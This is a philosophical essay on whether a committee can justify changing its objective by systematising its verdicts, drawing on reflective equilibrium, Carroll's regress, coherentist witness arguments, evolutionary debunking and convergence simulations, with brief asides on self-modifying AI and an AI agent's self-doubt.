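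Bondy's definition raises a difficulty specific to objectives. Evidence indicates that something is true, but an objective such as "save the most healthy years" cannot be true. The evidence would have to support a claim about the objective, such as that the committee ought to pursue it. Anyone who thinks that no such claim can be true will deny that the verdicts can be evidence for one. Smith partly avoids this problem by asking which general desire would make a person's desires more coherent, but he then needs to explain why coherence justifies a desire.

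### Judging by a value and promoting it

Someone might still say that the committee members have a higher objective, namely to have a well-supported aim, and that they promote it by choosing R.

McMullin distinguishes evaluating from valuing. We evaluate an antelope when we judge how fast it is. We value speed in antelopes when we judge that speed is good for an antelope to have, or that it matters more than strength. A zoologist could evaluate antelopes' speed without having any opinion about how much it matters. The members can likewise count how many verdicts R fits without deciding how important fit is.

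The count supports R only if fit is a good thing in an objective, so the members must also value fit. McMullin holds that scientists likewise both assess a theory's properties and value them. He lists several properties that scientists value, including predictive accuracy, consistency with other theories, and the power to unify separate fields. He calls such a property a characteristic value, meaning one that makes something better as a thing of its kind, as sharpness does for a knife or a retentive memory for a lawyer.

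Valuing something in this way is different from having it as an objective. A cook can judge knives by their sharpness without wanting to maximize the amount of sharpness in the world. Her objective is to cut onions, and she could still tell a good knife from a bad one if she gave up cooking.

We can test which attitude the members have towards fit. None of the four aims explains their verdict about the nurse who caught her infection on the ward. Suppose a pill would make them all forget that verdict. R would then fit nine verdicts out of nine rather than nine out of ten. If their objective were to have an aim that fits all their verdicts, they would have some reason to take the pill. But if they use fit to judge how much support an aim has, the pill only destroys evidence, and they would have no more reason to take it than a chemist has to destroy results that conflict with her hypothesis.

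Some agents might take the pill. *Value systematization* describes simplicity and the preservation of existing values as "meta-values", and a mind could presumably hold these as things to promote. Such an agent would be appealing to a further objective when it appealed to systematicity, but the committee doesn't have to treat systematicity as something to promote.

### What the Tortoise would not accept

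A colleague who opposes R could ask the members to write down their standard. They write that one objective has more support than another if it fits every verdict the other fits and some that the other doesn't, without using more principles. He then asks why, if R meets this standard, he should accept that R has more support.

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) is a story about this kind of demand. The two characters discuss a short argument from Euclid. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other (A). Two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing (B). Therefore the two sides are equal to each other (Z). The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and asks Achilles to force him to accept Z by logic.

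Achilles asks the Tortoise to grant a further claim, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it and has Achilles write it in his notebook. But he still doesn't accept Z, because he hasn't yet granted that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes that down as D, and they go on to E. When the narrator returns some months later, the notebook is nearly full, and the Tortoise thinks they have written down a thousand and one steps.

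Achilles wrongly treats a rule of reasoning as one more premise. However many premises he collects, someone still has to draw the conclusion, and drawing it is an act, not another premise. The committee's colleague makes the same demand as the Tortoise. If he won't draw the conclusion when R meets the standard, a second standard for applying the first won't help him.

People often reason by a standard without first stating it or having it as an aim. For example, most native English speakers follow rules about adjective order that they have never heard stated, and they say "a big red bus" without aiming at correct word order.

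It is less clear what following a rule consists in, a question Boghossian raises in *Epistemic Rules*. If it consisted in intending to conform, following a standard would involve something a bit like an aim. But an intention to conform is not an objective that the agent promotes. A chess player intends to make only legal moves, but she doesn't prolong the game to make more of them.

Carroll's story explains how an agent can reason by a standard without an endless series of further standards, but it doesn't show that the standard is a good one. Someone who reads tea leaves can also draw conclusions without writing down a premise about tea leaves. If the colleague's complaint is that fit and simplicity are the wrong standards, the members can't answer him by saying that he, like Carroll's tortoise, keeps demanding further premises.

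### Rebuilding the boat

If the members can revise fit and simplicity, they at least don't depend on a standard that is beyond question. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea. The sailors can replace any plank while standing on others, but they can never bring the ship into dry dock and start again from the keel.

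Astronomy went through a change of this kind. According to McMullin, medieval astronomers seemed to have to choose between the accurate predictions of Ptolemy's system and the coherent explanation of the heavens in Aristotle's. Philosophers such as Aquinas reluctantly concluded that there were two sorts of astronomy with different goals. Galileo then showed that a single science could provide both prediction and explanation, and it became reasonable to expect both from one theory. McMullin stresses that the world might have been one in which no single science could do this. Astronomers learned what to demand of a theory partly from how their theories turned out.

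Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, appears to set a limit on such changes. He distinguishes the rules a system follows, the mechanisms that change those rules, and the criteria by which the system judges the changes. He argues that whenever a system judges a change in a determinate way, some of its criteria must stay stable during the judgment, which he calls local evaluative closure.

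This counts against anyone who hopes to evaluate an objective while questioning everything at once. But it doesn't mean that some criterion must stay fixed forever. Every evaluation may need a stable criterion without all of them needing the same one, just as every person has a mother but not the same mother. Koch himself says that what is stable in one episode can be the target of change in another, so his principle fits both Neurath's picture and the repaired version of Laudan's model.

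Koch also describes a difficulty that he calls the evaluative lock. Suppose the members decide to judge simplicity by the length of an objective's principles rather than by their number. If the old criterion approves the change, then the new one has only the old one's authority. If some other criterion approves it, they have to say what that is and how it relates to the old one. He describes three ways in which a criterion can change nonetheless:

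- The agent's surroundings may gradually alter it without any decision.
- The agent may commit itself to an experience, such as having a child, knowing that this will change its preferences in ways it can't predict.
- An artificial system may try the change on a copy of itself and judge the result from its old point of view.

If the surroundings gradually alter the committee, that explains a change without justifying it. Trying out the change is more useful, and the committee can do this without copying itself. It could apply the new way of judging simplicity to decisions from the past five years and see whether the results make sense. As Koch would point out, it would still be judging those results by what it currently accepts.

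The lock resembles goal integrity, since in both cases the agent uses a goal or standard to judge whether to change that same goal or standard. But epistemic standards are not locked as firmly as the paperclip goal. The paperclip maximiser has only one standard, whereas an agent with several can use one to criticise another. If the committee repeatedly chose the simplest aim and found that it clashed with the next year's verdicts, the members would have evidence for giving simplicity less weight.

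The boat metaphor gives less guidance on which plank to replace. In a passage McMullin quotes, Karl Popper complained that Neurath let scientists delete any observation report but gave no rules for doing so, and so had thrown "empiricism overboard". Popper advised scientists to stop testing when they reach statements that are especially easy to test, since investigators are likely to agree about them. McMullin notes that ease of testing is a value here rather than a strict rule, because two investigators could disagree about how easy a statement is to test. The advice is still sensible, and the committee could follow it by relying most on verdicts that nearly everyone shares, such as that it should treat more patients rather than fewer when the patients are otherwise alike.

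One standard may have to be exempt from revision. McMullin discusses Hilary Putnam, who held that we revise our standards of rational acceptability but treated coherence as a kind of super-criterion, and called anyone who rejects it sick. McMullin asks what argument Putnam could give for that diagnosis. There is a partial argument for consistency, which is part of coherence. An agent that didn't mind contradicting itself could keep every verdict and every aim, whatever conflicts arose between them. So an agent that uses verdicts to test its aims probably can't give up consistency altogether. If that makes consistency a standard nobody could revise, it is a very weak one, since Q, R and the aim of making paperclips are all consistent.

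### Can a standard support itself?

The committee's standards may be open to revision, but that alone doesn't support them. The same three options from the beginning apply here. Either a further standard supports fit and simplicity, or they support themselves, or nothing supports them.

Piper, in *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, rejects self-support in a related case. On one version of the view she criticises, a rational agent must organise all its ends to maximise utility, which roughly means satisfying them as fully and efficiently as possible. This requirement outranks all the agent's other ends. Piper points out that she can't persuade someone to organise his ends this way by telling him that it would maximise utility. She calls a higher-order criterion invoked to justify itself "merely redundant". The justification would have to come from elsewhere, but on the view she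 criticises there is no other source.

Her point applies to the committee if its members defend systematicity by saying that it makes their views more systematic. It applies less to an agent with several independent standards, because the agent can defend one by appeal to the others. McMullin defends the values of science in this way. He thinks scientists have learned from experience that insisting on coherence and fertility tends to produce more accurate theories in the long run, and that philosophers can explain why those values suit the search for knowledge. But each of these arguments relies on other standards, including standards for learning from experience, so if we keep asking for justification, we eventually return to a standard we have already used.

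Logicians have discussed the clearest example of this. Modus ponens is the rule that allows us to infer B from "if A then B" together with A. We can argue that the rule never leads from truths to a falsehood:

1. If "if A then B" and A are both true, then B is true, because of what "if" means.
2. Suppose that they are both true.
3. Then B is true.

The step from 1 and 2 to 3 is an instance of modus ponens. The argument uses the rule without including it as a premise, and philosophers call such arguments rule-circular. Dogramaci reports in *Knowledge of Validity* that Michael Dummett, Michael Friedman and Paul Boghossian have defended them. These defenders claim only that people who already reason by modus ponens can gain justification for believing that it is valid, and they don't expect to convince a sceptic who refuses to use it.

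Critics object that rule-circular arguments can support bad rules too. One such rule is to believe whatever one's ancestors believed. If our ancestors believed in following their own ancestors, then by this rule we should believe that the rule is a good one. Someone who already follows it can argue for it in much the same way as we argued for modus ponens. Boghossian and his defenders need to explain why only the argument for modus ponens justifies its rule. They can't just say that modus ponens passes its own test, because the ancestor rule does too.

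Applying a standard to itself can still expose some poor standards, even if it can't identify the best of those that remain. Someone who follows the rule "believe only what you have proved" seems bound not to believe the rule itself, since nobody has proved it. Similarly, a committee might find that its method of comparing aims does badly when checked against its own considered verdicts about good and bad arguments.

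Philosophers meet the same problem when they ask whether a source of belief, such as eyesight or memory, is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes a dilemma. If we may use a source before knowing that it is reliable, we can apparently use it to establish its own reliability, which seems too easy. If we must first know that it is reliable, we need another source to establish this, and we risk knowing nothing at all. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, examined the prospects for justifying claims of reliability given this circularity, and considered his results mostly optimistic.

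Another response is to accept that the justification ends somewhere. Ichikawa argues in *Circularity and Objective Rational Norms* that in some disputes about rationality, every argument on either side begs the question, and that some norms are nevertheless simply correct. If so, a person can be right to use a standard that she can't defend to everyone.

But a supporter of Q could then say, without giving a reason, that saving the most healthy years is correct. If unsupported standards are acceptable, it seems arbitrary to rule out unsupported aims. The committee's best answer is that its members disagree about Q, but both sides already use fit and simplicity, including when they decide whether a new chart predicts survival better than the old one. A justification that rests on standards both sides use can settle their dispute, even if it wouldn't convince someone who used neither standard.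 The supporter of Q could give up fit and simplicity to save his aim, but he would then have trouble explaining how he judges anything else.

The committee would still have to assume that verdicts about patients are evidence about what to aim for, an assumption it doesn't need for survival charts. The standards don't supply that assumption, and an instrumentalist will reject it.

### Why should the evidence move anyone?

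Suppose the evidence does support R. A member who holds Q might agree and still ask why she should pursue R. An argument can establish that the evidence supports an objective without explaining why that should change what someone pursues.

A commenter on *Value systematization* takes up the second question. Suppose a person values X, Y and Z for their own sake, and a simpler value W would generate all three. The commenter asks why she would ever rewrite herself to care about W instead. She might use W as a shortcut for quick decisions, but she would check from time to time that it still served the original three. The commenter concludes that if she does replace them with W, a drive to systematise must itself be one of her values, and strong enough to outweigh several others combined.

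If this is right, the further objective is still needed. The evidence might support R even if nobody aimed at systematicity, but nobody would move to R without that aim.

Ngo replies that the original values are often not definite enough to keep. Someone who values both honesty and kindness may have no procedure for cases where they conflict, and may not even know what counts as a lie. She can keep her values as they are, though they will make less sense and leave many cases unsettled, or she can change them by replacing them with something simpler. Ngo expects capable minds to notice and correct parts of their thinking that don't make sense.

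The commenter objects that people do act when their values conflict. They hesitate, then follow whichever value turns out to be stronger. Ngo rightly replies that this often leaves them unable to say what they would do next time, or why. But even if they need a definite rule, it doesn't have to be W. They could add a special clause to the old values for each conflict, as P did when it listed exceptions to saving the most lives. Ngo's reply is a better explanation of why a mind might tidy up its values than of why this should lead to a new final objective.

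The committee is in a better position than the commenter's example suggests, because its members already care about the things their verdicts are about. The member who judged that the patient ill since childhood should have the bed also minded that he had gone without good years and might now lose the rest. This concern arose together with her verdict, which supports R. Q leaves the concern out, so she already has a reason to move away from Q and doesn't need a separate love of system to overcome her attachment to it.

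The commenter could answer that in this case R is only a shortcut to satisfying those concerns. We can tell whether someone uses R as a shortcut or has adopted it as an objective by looking at new cases. When R gives an answer about a kind of patient the committee has never met, someone who uses R as a shortcut has no verdict to check it against and no particular reason to care whether the answer is carried out, while someone who has adopted R as an objective does care. Smith thinks a rational person's capacity for coherence can take her from using R as a shortcut to adopting it as an objective. Some people have a lot of this capacity, perhaps too much. Ngo describes someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only as a means, and starts lying whenever it is useful.

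Carroll's regress has a practical counterpart that lends Smith some support. Suppose a person who accepts that R is better supported won't pursue it unless she also wants to pursue well-supported aims. We can then ask why that want, added to her belief, should lead her to pursue R. If each step needs a further want to connect it to the next, she will never act, so at some point she has to respond to her reasons without a further want. But this shows only that some steps need no further want, not that the step from evidence to objective is one of them.

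The paperclip maximiser could correctly work out which objective a set of verdicts supported and still go on making paperclips, without misjudging the evidence or choosing bad means to its end. So the proposal can justify a change only to agents already disposed to let their verdicts shape what they pursue.

### When an agent distrusts its own standards

A committee may also find that the evidence favours R while doubting its own ability to judge. Suppose an adviser with an excellent record warns the members that committees which revise their aims after distressing cases usually reason badly. She doesn't identify a particular mistake in their argument. The members think she is probably right about them, but when they recheck their argument, R still seems better supported.

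Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, examines the corresponding problem about belief. An AI agent finds a software flaw by sound reasoning, but a reliable evaluator mistakenly warns it that the reasoning is probably defective. The agent accepts the warning and still believes its conclusion. Some epistemologists hold that the warning removes the agent's justification, so it should give up the conclusion. Others hold that if the reasoning was sound, the agent should give up its doubt instead. Still others think it may be rational to keep both the conclusion and the doubt.

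Agolli argues that the agent can't tell from the conflict which to revise. He imagines a thousand conclusions that an evaluator has warned about, of which only 100 came from sound reasoning. The agent scores a point for keeping one of these, loses a point for keeping one of the other 900, and scores nothing for giving a conclusion up. It scores 0 if it gives up every conclusion and −800 if it keeps them all. But suppose an internal signal is present in 95 of the 100 sound cases and only 45 of the 900 defective ones. If the agent keeps only the conclusions with this signal, it scores 95 − 45 = 50.

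The agent has no access to the signal, so its judgement of its own reasoning must now rely on a different clue. In Agolli's example this judgement is right in 920 of the thousand cases, yet it rejects 101 of the 140 conclusions that the agent keeps, and 57 of those 101 are sound. If the agent followed it, the score would fall from 50 to 37. A judgement that is right in nearly all cases can be wrong in most of the cases where it would overrule the agent, because those cases are far from a random sample.

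He concludes that self-criticism should lead an agent to check a conclusion but shouldn't automatically make it give the conclusion up. To justify giving it up automatically, we would need evidence that deferring to the criticism improves the agent's judgement when the criticism and the conclusion conflict. Even if the agent keeps its belief, it may have good reason to delay an irreversible action while it investigates.

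The committee can follow some of this advice by asking outsiders to examine the argument for R and by trying R on old cases before using it for new ones. It shouldn't argue that the warning must be mistaken this time because R is clearly right, since it could dismiss any warning that way. The warning doesn't justify returning to Q either, because the members adopted Q after the distressing case of the nineteen-year-old, and the adviser's doubts apply to that change as well.

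But the comparison Agolli recommends is harder to make for objectives. His numbers are invented, and he says no study has yet measured the kind of signal of sound reasoning his example needs. For software flaws, though, researchers could in principle collect a record by checking later which conclusions came from sound reasoning. A committee that has changed its aim twice has very little record, and could check that record only by using the verdicts and standards the adviser told it to doubt.

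Its members also can't doubt everything at once. They believe the adviser because she has been right before, and trusting her record relies on the same habit of judging claims by how well they fit the evidence. If they distrusted that habit completely, they would have no reason left to listen to her.

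## Does a more systematic objective deserve more confidence?

The committee preferred R to Q because R accounts for one more verdict with the same number of principles. How much confidence this should give the members depends on what the verdicts are evidence of. Consistent thermometer readings are evidence about the weather because thermometers respond to it. Horoscopes don't respond to the weather, so agreement among them isn't evidence about it.

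### Three readings of the evidence

Realists hold that some objectives are worth pursuing whatever anyone thinks of them. They treat a verdict as evidence about what is worth pursuing, much as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature. If the verdicts are reliable enough and R systematises them better than Q does, R is more likely to be correct. The members could be wrong even if R fitted every verdict they ever reached.

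Constructivists hold that facts about value depend on the attitudes of those who value things. On this view, an objective is worth pursuing if it would emerge from people's verdicts by the right procedure. If the members completed that procedure, no further fact could show that they had got it wrong. A gain in systematicity is then a step in the procedure, but it may not lead towards the final result, because the next fifty verdicts might still favour Q.

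Humeans treat a verdict as a report of what the agent already wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the principles in a reflective equilibrium as candidate representations of a person's moral outlook, which fits this reading, though a realist could accept it too. If R represents the members' outlook better than Q did, they have corrected a mistake about what they wanted. This is the easiest kind of gain to establish but also the least ambitious, since an instrumentalist has no objection to it.

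The readings have different implications when another hospital's committee starts from different verdicts and ends with an equally systematic case for saving the most lives. A realist will say that at least one committee is mistaken. A constructivist may say that each aim is correct for the committee that reached it, unless the right procedure would eventually lead both to the same aim. A Humean will say that the two committees want different things.

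### Tidying unreliable verdicts

Richard Brandt objected in the 1970s that people can hold a moral conviction firmly even if it isn't credible. If they start with prejudices and make them coherent, they still have prejudices. Brandt thought that coherence could make convictions more credible only if some of them deserved belief for a reason other than coherence, as reports of observation do.

Rawls's conditions on considered judgements are a partial answer. *The Ethics of Agency* (Smith 2025) reads them as an attempt to say when confidence in a judgement is reasonable at the outset. A judge who is calm, well informed and has nothing to gain avoids many known causes of error. But avoiding them does not show that the judge is responding to anything, just as shielding a thermometer from draughts and sunlight does not show that it contains the mercury it needs to work.

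A realist can also reply that Brandt asks too much, since we trust memory even though we can't show that it's credible without relying on it. This is fair, but we can check memories by observation in a way that we can't check moral judgements. Someone who remembers leaving her keys in the kitchen can go and look. The committee can check whether the nineteen-year-old would have survived, but it has no similar way to check whether he should have had the bed.

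Peter Singer based his version of the objection on the origins of our intuitive judgements. He suggested that many of them are left over from religions we no longer believe in, from distorted attitudes to sex, or from customs that once helped a group survive. If so, a theory that fitted them all would preserve errors that a better theory should expose. Singer preferred to start from a few principles that seem self-evident on reflection, as the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had done.

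Defenders of reflective equilibrium can also use Singer's histories. If the members learn that one of their verdicts comes from an old rule against treating unmarried mothers, they have a reason to drop that verdict. But they have this reason only if they already judge that the rule was bad, so they are using some moral judgements to correct others. Singer's approach faces the same problem, because a principle that seems self-evident is also a belief with a history. His objection is therefore a good reason to investigate particular verdicts, but it gives weaker support for distrusting them all equally.

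Brandt's objection matters most on the realist reading. A Humean needs the verdicts to be accurate about what the members want, which is a much weaker requirement, and a constructivist needs them to be suitable materials for constructing an objective. Few constructivists would accept just any verdicts, though, since those reached in a panic would presumably be poor materials.

### Two witnesses

Epistemologists have worked out how coherence can support the reports of unreliable sources more exactly than moral philosophers have. The usual example is a court in which several doubtful witnesses tell the same story. C. I. Lewis (1946) thought their agreement could make the story highly probable, as long as each witness had some initial credibility. Laurence BonJour (1985) replied that they needed none, because enough agreement among independent witnesses would eventually leave truth-telling as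 the only available explanation.

Suppose the police think there is a 10 per cent chance that Robert was at the scene of a robbery. Two witnesses who have never met then say that he was. Call Robert's presence A and the two reports E<sub>1</sub> and E<sub>2</sub>. The reports are independent in the relevant sense if, once we know whether Robert was there, learning what one witness said tells us nothing more about what the other will say. In that case we can multiply the odds on A by a factor for each report:

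$$\frac{P(A\mid E_1,E_2)}{P(\neg A\mid E_1,E_2)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}\times\frac{P(E_1\mid A)}{P(E_1\mid \neg A)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid A)}{P(E_2\mid \neg A)}$$

If each witness would place Robert at the scene with probability 0.6 when he was there and 0.3 when he wasn't, each report doubles the odds that he was there, from 1:9 to 2:9 and then to 4:9. The table compares these witnesses with two other pairs.

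| Chance that a witness says Robert was there | Probability after one report | Probability after two reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 if he was, 0.3 if he wasn't | 18% | 31% |
| 0.3 either way | 10% | 10% |
| 0.3 if he was, 0.6 if he wasn't | 5% | 3% |

The second pair agree just as well as the first, but their agreement isn't evidence either way about whether Robert was at the scene. They would both place him there only 9 per cent of the time, whether or not he was there. BonJour's view is tempting because such agreement is rare. When witnesses tend to be wrong, agreement makes their story less probable.

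Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, extended an earlier proof by Michael Huemer to witnesses whose reports differ but support each other, for example that Robert owns a gun and that he is a professional criminal. This is closer to the committee's situation, because the committee's verdicts are about different patients and R connects them.

Coherentists have several replies, including one from Huemer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, he came to think that his own proof had used the wrong definitions, and he defends the coherence theory in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* He now says that a source lacks credibility of its own if its report of A leaves the probability of A unchanged when the other source fails to confirm it. On this definition, agreement can raise the probability.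 But the probability of A after one report is an average of its probability if the second source agrees and its probability if the second source doesn't. If agreement would raise the probability and disagreement would leave it unchanged, then the first report has already raised it a little. Someone on Lewis's side could reasonably call that credibility.

*Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Duddy, 2013) shows that the proofs don't apply when witnesses also agree on incidental details. *Coherence & Confirmation* (Poston, 2021) argues that the results have limited importance for theories of justification. *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* argues that coherentists can accept that single reports have credibility, as long as they deny that a belief can be justified without support from other beliefs. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Against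 Coherence* answers that granting single reports credibility abandons a central motivation for coherentism.

The committee doesn't have to settle that dispute, because it doesn't need coherence to give credibility to verdicts that have none. If each verdict is even slightly more likely to be reached when it is correct than when it isn't, and the verdicts are reasonably independent, then an objective that unites many of them can deserve much more confidence than any one of them. So Brandt was right that the verdicts need some credibility of their own, but they may need only a little.

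Independence is harder to secure. If the second witness repeats what the first one told her, the probability stays at 18 per cent. The committee's members trained at similar hospitals and talked about the nineteen-year-old for weeks, so their agreement about him may be little better evidence than one person's opinion. They would learn more if each wrote down a verdict before the discussion. Olsson adds that if one report slightly influences another, their agreement still raises the probability, but by less.

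Wide scope needs separate treatment. Adding a claim to a set can make the set more coherent, but it can't make the whole set more probable. Olsson discusses a detective story by Peter Klein and Ted Warfield in which strong evidence points to Mr Dunnit, but a credible witness saw him two hundred miles away. The detective then discovers that Dunnit has an identical twin. Her beliefs now hang together better, but she also believes one more thing that could be false. Similarly, an objective that covered schools and prisons as well as hospital beds would be more impressive than R, and it would have more ways to go wrong. Olsson thinks we should compare how likely the claims are given that someone believes them, since a belief can itself be evidence. The twin might then be worth adding, but only because the detective has good evidence that he exists. (Q and R answer the same cases, so this problem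 does not affect the choice between them.)

### Verdicts with an evolutionary history

In 2006 Sharon Street gave a more general reason to doubt that verdicts are credible signs of independent facts. She argued that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, and that realists have to explain how this influence relates to the facts about value. If the two are unrelated, our verdicts could be mostly right only by an extraordinary coincidence. If they are related, perhaps because ancestors who grasped these facts left more descendants, realists are making a scientific claim, and there is a better explanation. People who valued their children looked after them, and the children survived, which explains why this attitude spread without supposing that anyone detected a fact about value.

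Her argument casts doubt on the verdict that led to the committee's reforms. We might expect selection to produce roughly this tendency to rescue a nineteen-year-old ahead of two people in their late eighties, since the young can still have children. The verdict about the patient who has been ill since childhood, which favours R over Q, has no such obvious explanation. Someone could suggest that groups stayed together better when they comforted unlucky members, but that would be a guess.

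Realists can reply that evolution gave people general reasoning abilities, which they now use on questions that made no difference to their ancestors' survival, such as those of advanced mathematics. People may likewise have reasoned their way from caring about relatives to caring about strangers. But moral reasoning needs starting points, and these may have the same history as the verdicts. A realist might accept this and add that survival is usually good, so selection pushed people roughly in the right direction. That would explain the match without a coincidence, but it relies on a value judgement that selection would have given us whether or not it was true.

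Street herself concluded that realism is false, not that our verdicts are worthless. If what is valuable depends on what people value, it is no coincidence that the two match. So someone convinced by her argument can keep R by adopting a constructivist reading, but has to accept that creatures with a different history might correctly value very different things.

### Would everyone reach the same objective?

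If careful people with different starting points all arrived at R, that would be some evidence that they had discovered something and hadn't just made their own opinions more consistent. Smith once expected this kind of agreement about basic desires as more people learned to argue well about ethics. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord and David Sobel were among the philosophers who doubted it. A person makes her desires coherent by adjusting the ones she has, so people who start with different desires, such as a devoted gardener and a devoted chess player, may each reach a coherent set without getting any closer to each other.

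Smith now explains the failure of his argument with two imaginary philosophers called Shinger and Shcanlon. Both reason excellently and consider each other's premises. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon ends up with a theory based on what people could agree to. To say that one of them has reasoned badly, we need to know which premises deserve belief. We can't answer that the right premises are those that lead to knowledge of what is desirable, because the argument was supposed to establish that there is something to know. In the book, Smith had tried to exclude bad reasoners as guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he found he couldn't identify either without assuming which conclusions were right.

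Smith's later argument starts from what an agent is. We can call something a good parasite if it lives well off its host, even if we don't approve of parasites. In the same sense, he thinks, a good agent is one that reliably does what it has reason to do. Its future self may get in the way by wanting something different, and so may other agents. An agent's success is therefore more secure if every agent wants everyone to have the abilities agents need, and wants not to interfere with anyone's use of them. Smith concludes that all ideal agents share these two desires, whatever else they want.

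This agreement is much narrower than the one he first expected, and it doesn't come from systematising verdicts. It also doesn't help the committee choose between Q and R, because both are ways of helping people and Smith's two desires don't determine which patient to help first. Someone could also accept that the two desires would make her a better agent and still ask why she should care about being one, just as a tapeworm that could reflect might ask why it should care about being a good parasite.

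Simulations show more exactly how much different starting points matter. In one set, researchers used the formal model of Beisbart and colleagues to create 13,000 artificial topics, each with seven sentences and randomly generated arguments linking them. They gave two agents different random commitments on each topic. In 2,444 of the pairs, each agent reached exactly one full equilibrium, a state with the best available score and a theory that completely matched her commitments. The two agents reached the same equilibrium in 648 of these pairs, or about 27 per cent.

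A weaker form of agreement, compatibility, was more common. The researchers called two positions compatible if an agent could accept both without contradiction. Among pairs of agents that both reached a full equilibrium, 7 per cent had compatible starting positions and 31 per cent had compatible final ones. The researchers also tried every possible set of starting commitments on thirty more topics. A typical topic had about 870 starting points that led to a full equilibrium, but only 22 different end points. The method therefore rules out a great deal, but for every sentence on every topic, some starting point led to accepting it and another led to denying it.

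*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) modelled ten agents who each begin with a rule and consider one case at a time. When the rule conflicts with an intuition, an agent can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the rule, or change how closely a case must match the rule. When the starting rules varied, the ten agents ended with close to ten different equilibria. When they started with the same rule, they agreed more, but they still tended to diverge as they had more intuitions, because they could respond differently to each conflict. They came close to full agreement only when they also shared much else, such as the order of the cases and a view about which features mattered most.

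The agents in that model work alone, unlike members of real committees, who talk to each other. *Precedent and interpersonal convergence in the method of reflective equilibrium* adds precedents set by other agents and finds that more connections between agents encourage agreement but don't guarantee it. We can't infer from small artificial examples how often real people would agree, and Freivogel and Cacean warn against drawing general conclusions from their own tests of how well versions of the formal model perform.

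These results count most against a realist who thinks reaching equilibrium is enough to justify an objective, because incompatible equilibria can't all be correct. But more agreement wouldn't necessarily have supported her view. In the tests with the formal model, compatible results became more common when systematicity had more weight, apparently because it left fewer theories to choose from. The agents then agreed partly because they shared a preference for simple theories, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that those theories are correct.

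### Simplicity and vocabulary

The committee's aim P is to save the most lives, with three listed exceptions. It fits the same nine verdicts as R but has four principles, while R has two. In the formal model, with ten cases, P's systematicity score is 1 − (3/10)² = 0.91 and R's is 1 − (1/10)² = 0.99.

A supporter of P could reply by defining the patients with the "strongest claim" as whichever patients P would treat. P then becomes "treat the patients with the strongest claim", which is a single principle and scores 1. If the supporter also extended the definition to cover the nurse who caught her infection on the ward, the aim would fit all ten verdicts with one principle and get a perfect score, although the supporter would have learned nothing about how to allocate hospital beds.

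The best-known example of this problem comes from Nelson Goodman's work on induction. He defined a thing as "grue" if we examine it before a certain date and it is green, or if we don't and it is blue. "All emeralds are grue" is as short as "all emeralds are green", and fits every emerald examined before the date equally well. The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". We therefore learn little from counting the words or principles in a theory until we have chosen a vocabulary.

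David Lewis faced the same difficulty in his account of the laws of nature. On his view, the laws are the general statements in the system that best combines simplicity with information about the world. But someone could take any complicated system, define a predicate F that applies only to things in worlds where the system is true, and restate the system as "everything is F". Lewis answered that we should compare systems in terms that refer to natural properties, which mark real similarities between things. This requirement excludes F but plausibly allows mass.

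Realists about value could say that some evaluative properties are natural in this sense, but they have no equivalent of physics for identifying which ones. More modestly, the committee can state every aim in the words its members already used to describe patients before they compared the aims, such as age, chance of survival and years of illness. It would then have to spell out "strongest claim" in those words, which brings back P's exceptions.

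This stops the obvious trick, but the members' words may reflect their habits. A hospital that has always recorded healthy years can state Q in a line, while one that records only deaths would have to explain what counts as health and how to compare a year in pain with a year in a wheelchair. One aim could therefore be simpler to state than another partly because of how the hospital keeps its records. On the Humean reading this matters less, because the words people use to sort cases may show what they care about. A realist needs some reason to think that the same words fit the facts about value.

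### Does value have a simple structure?

Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy deny that there is a simple pattern to find. Dancy argues that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing, or count against it, in another. We usually have a reason to do something if it would give people pleasure, but the pleasure a crowd takes in a public hanging makes the hanging worse. If Dancy is right, we can't assume that what matters in one case will matter in the same way in the next.

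A particularist would not be surprised that R fails on the nurse. A patient's job at the hospital might matter if she caught her infection caring for others there, but not if she caught it on holiday, and it might count against her if she used her position to jump the queue. If so, members who keep looking for a general principle to cover the nurse might be trying to remove a difference they ought to respect.

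Defenders of principles can reply that a principle may include the conditions under which a feature matters. For example, the committee might give priority to people who took a risk for other patients, and the nurse on holiday wouldn't qualify. Dancy's examples don't show that defenders will run out of such conditions, but nobody has shown that a manageable number is enough. If it isn't, a simple objective will go wrong more often as the cases become less familiar.

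The members can get some evidence about this from Rawls's test of new cases. They could fix R and P in the spring, have colleagues who know neither aim judge new cases over the summer, and compare both aims with those verdicts. A long list of exceptions can fit old verdicts by matching accidental influences on them, such as a tiring night shift, so we would expect it to do worse on new ones. If R predicts the new verdicts better, its simplicity reflects a real pattern in how people judge. This would satisfy a Humean. A realist would have learned that the verdicts are consistent, but not that they are right, and a particularist could suspect that the summer's cases were too ordinary.

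### Why people simplify

Many people find simple moral theories attractive, and someone might take this as a sign that simplicity leads to the truth. A reader who commented on *Value systematization* offers four explanations that have nothing to do with truth:

- To reason explicitly with our values we have to put them into words or symbols, and we can't handle very complicated ones.
- Moral philosophers may compete for status in a game that rewards theories for being simple and for matching many intuitions.
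- In everyday life, people gain by showing that they hold values their community approves of, and simple values are easier to show.
- People may carry over a preference for simplicity from beliefs about the world, where it works well, to values, where it may not.

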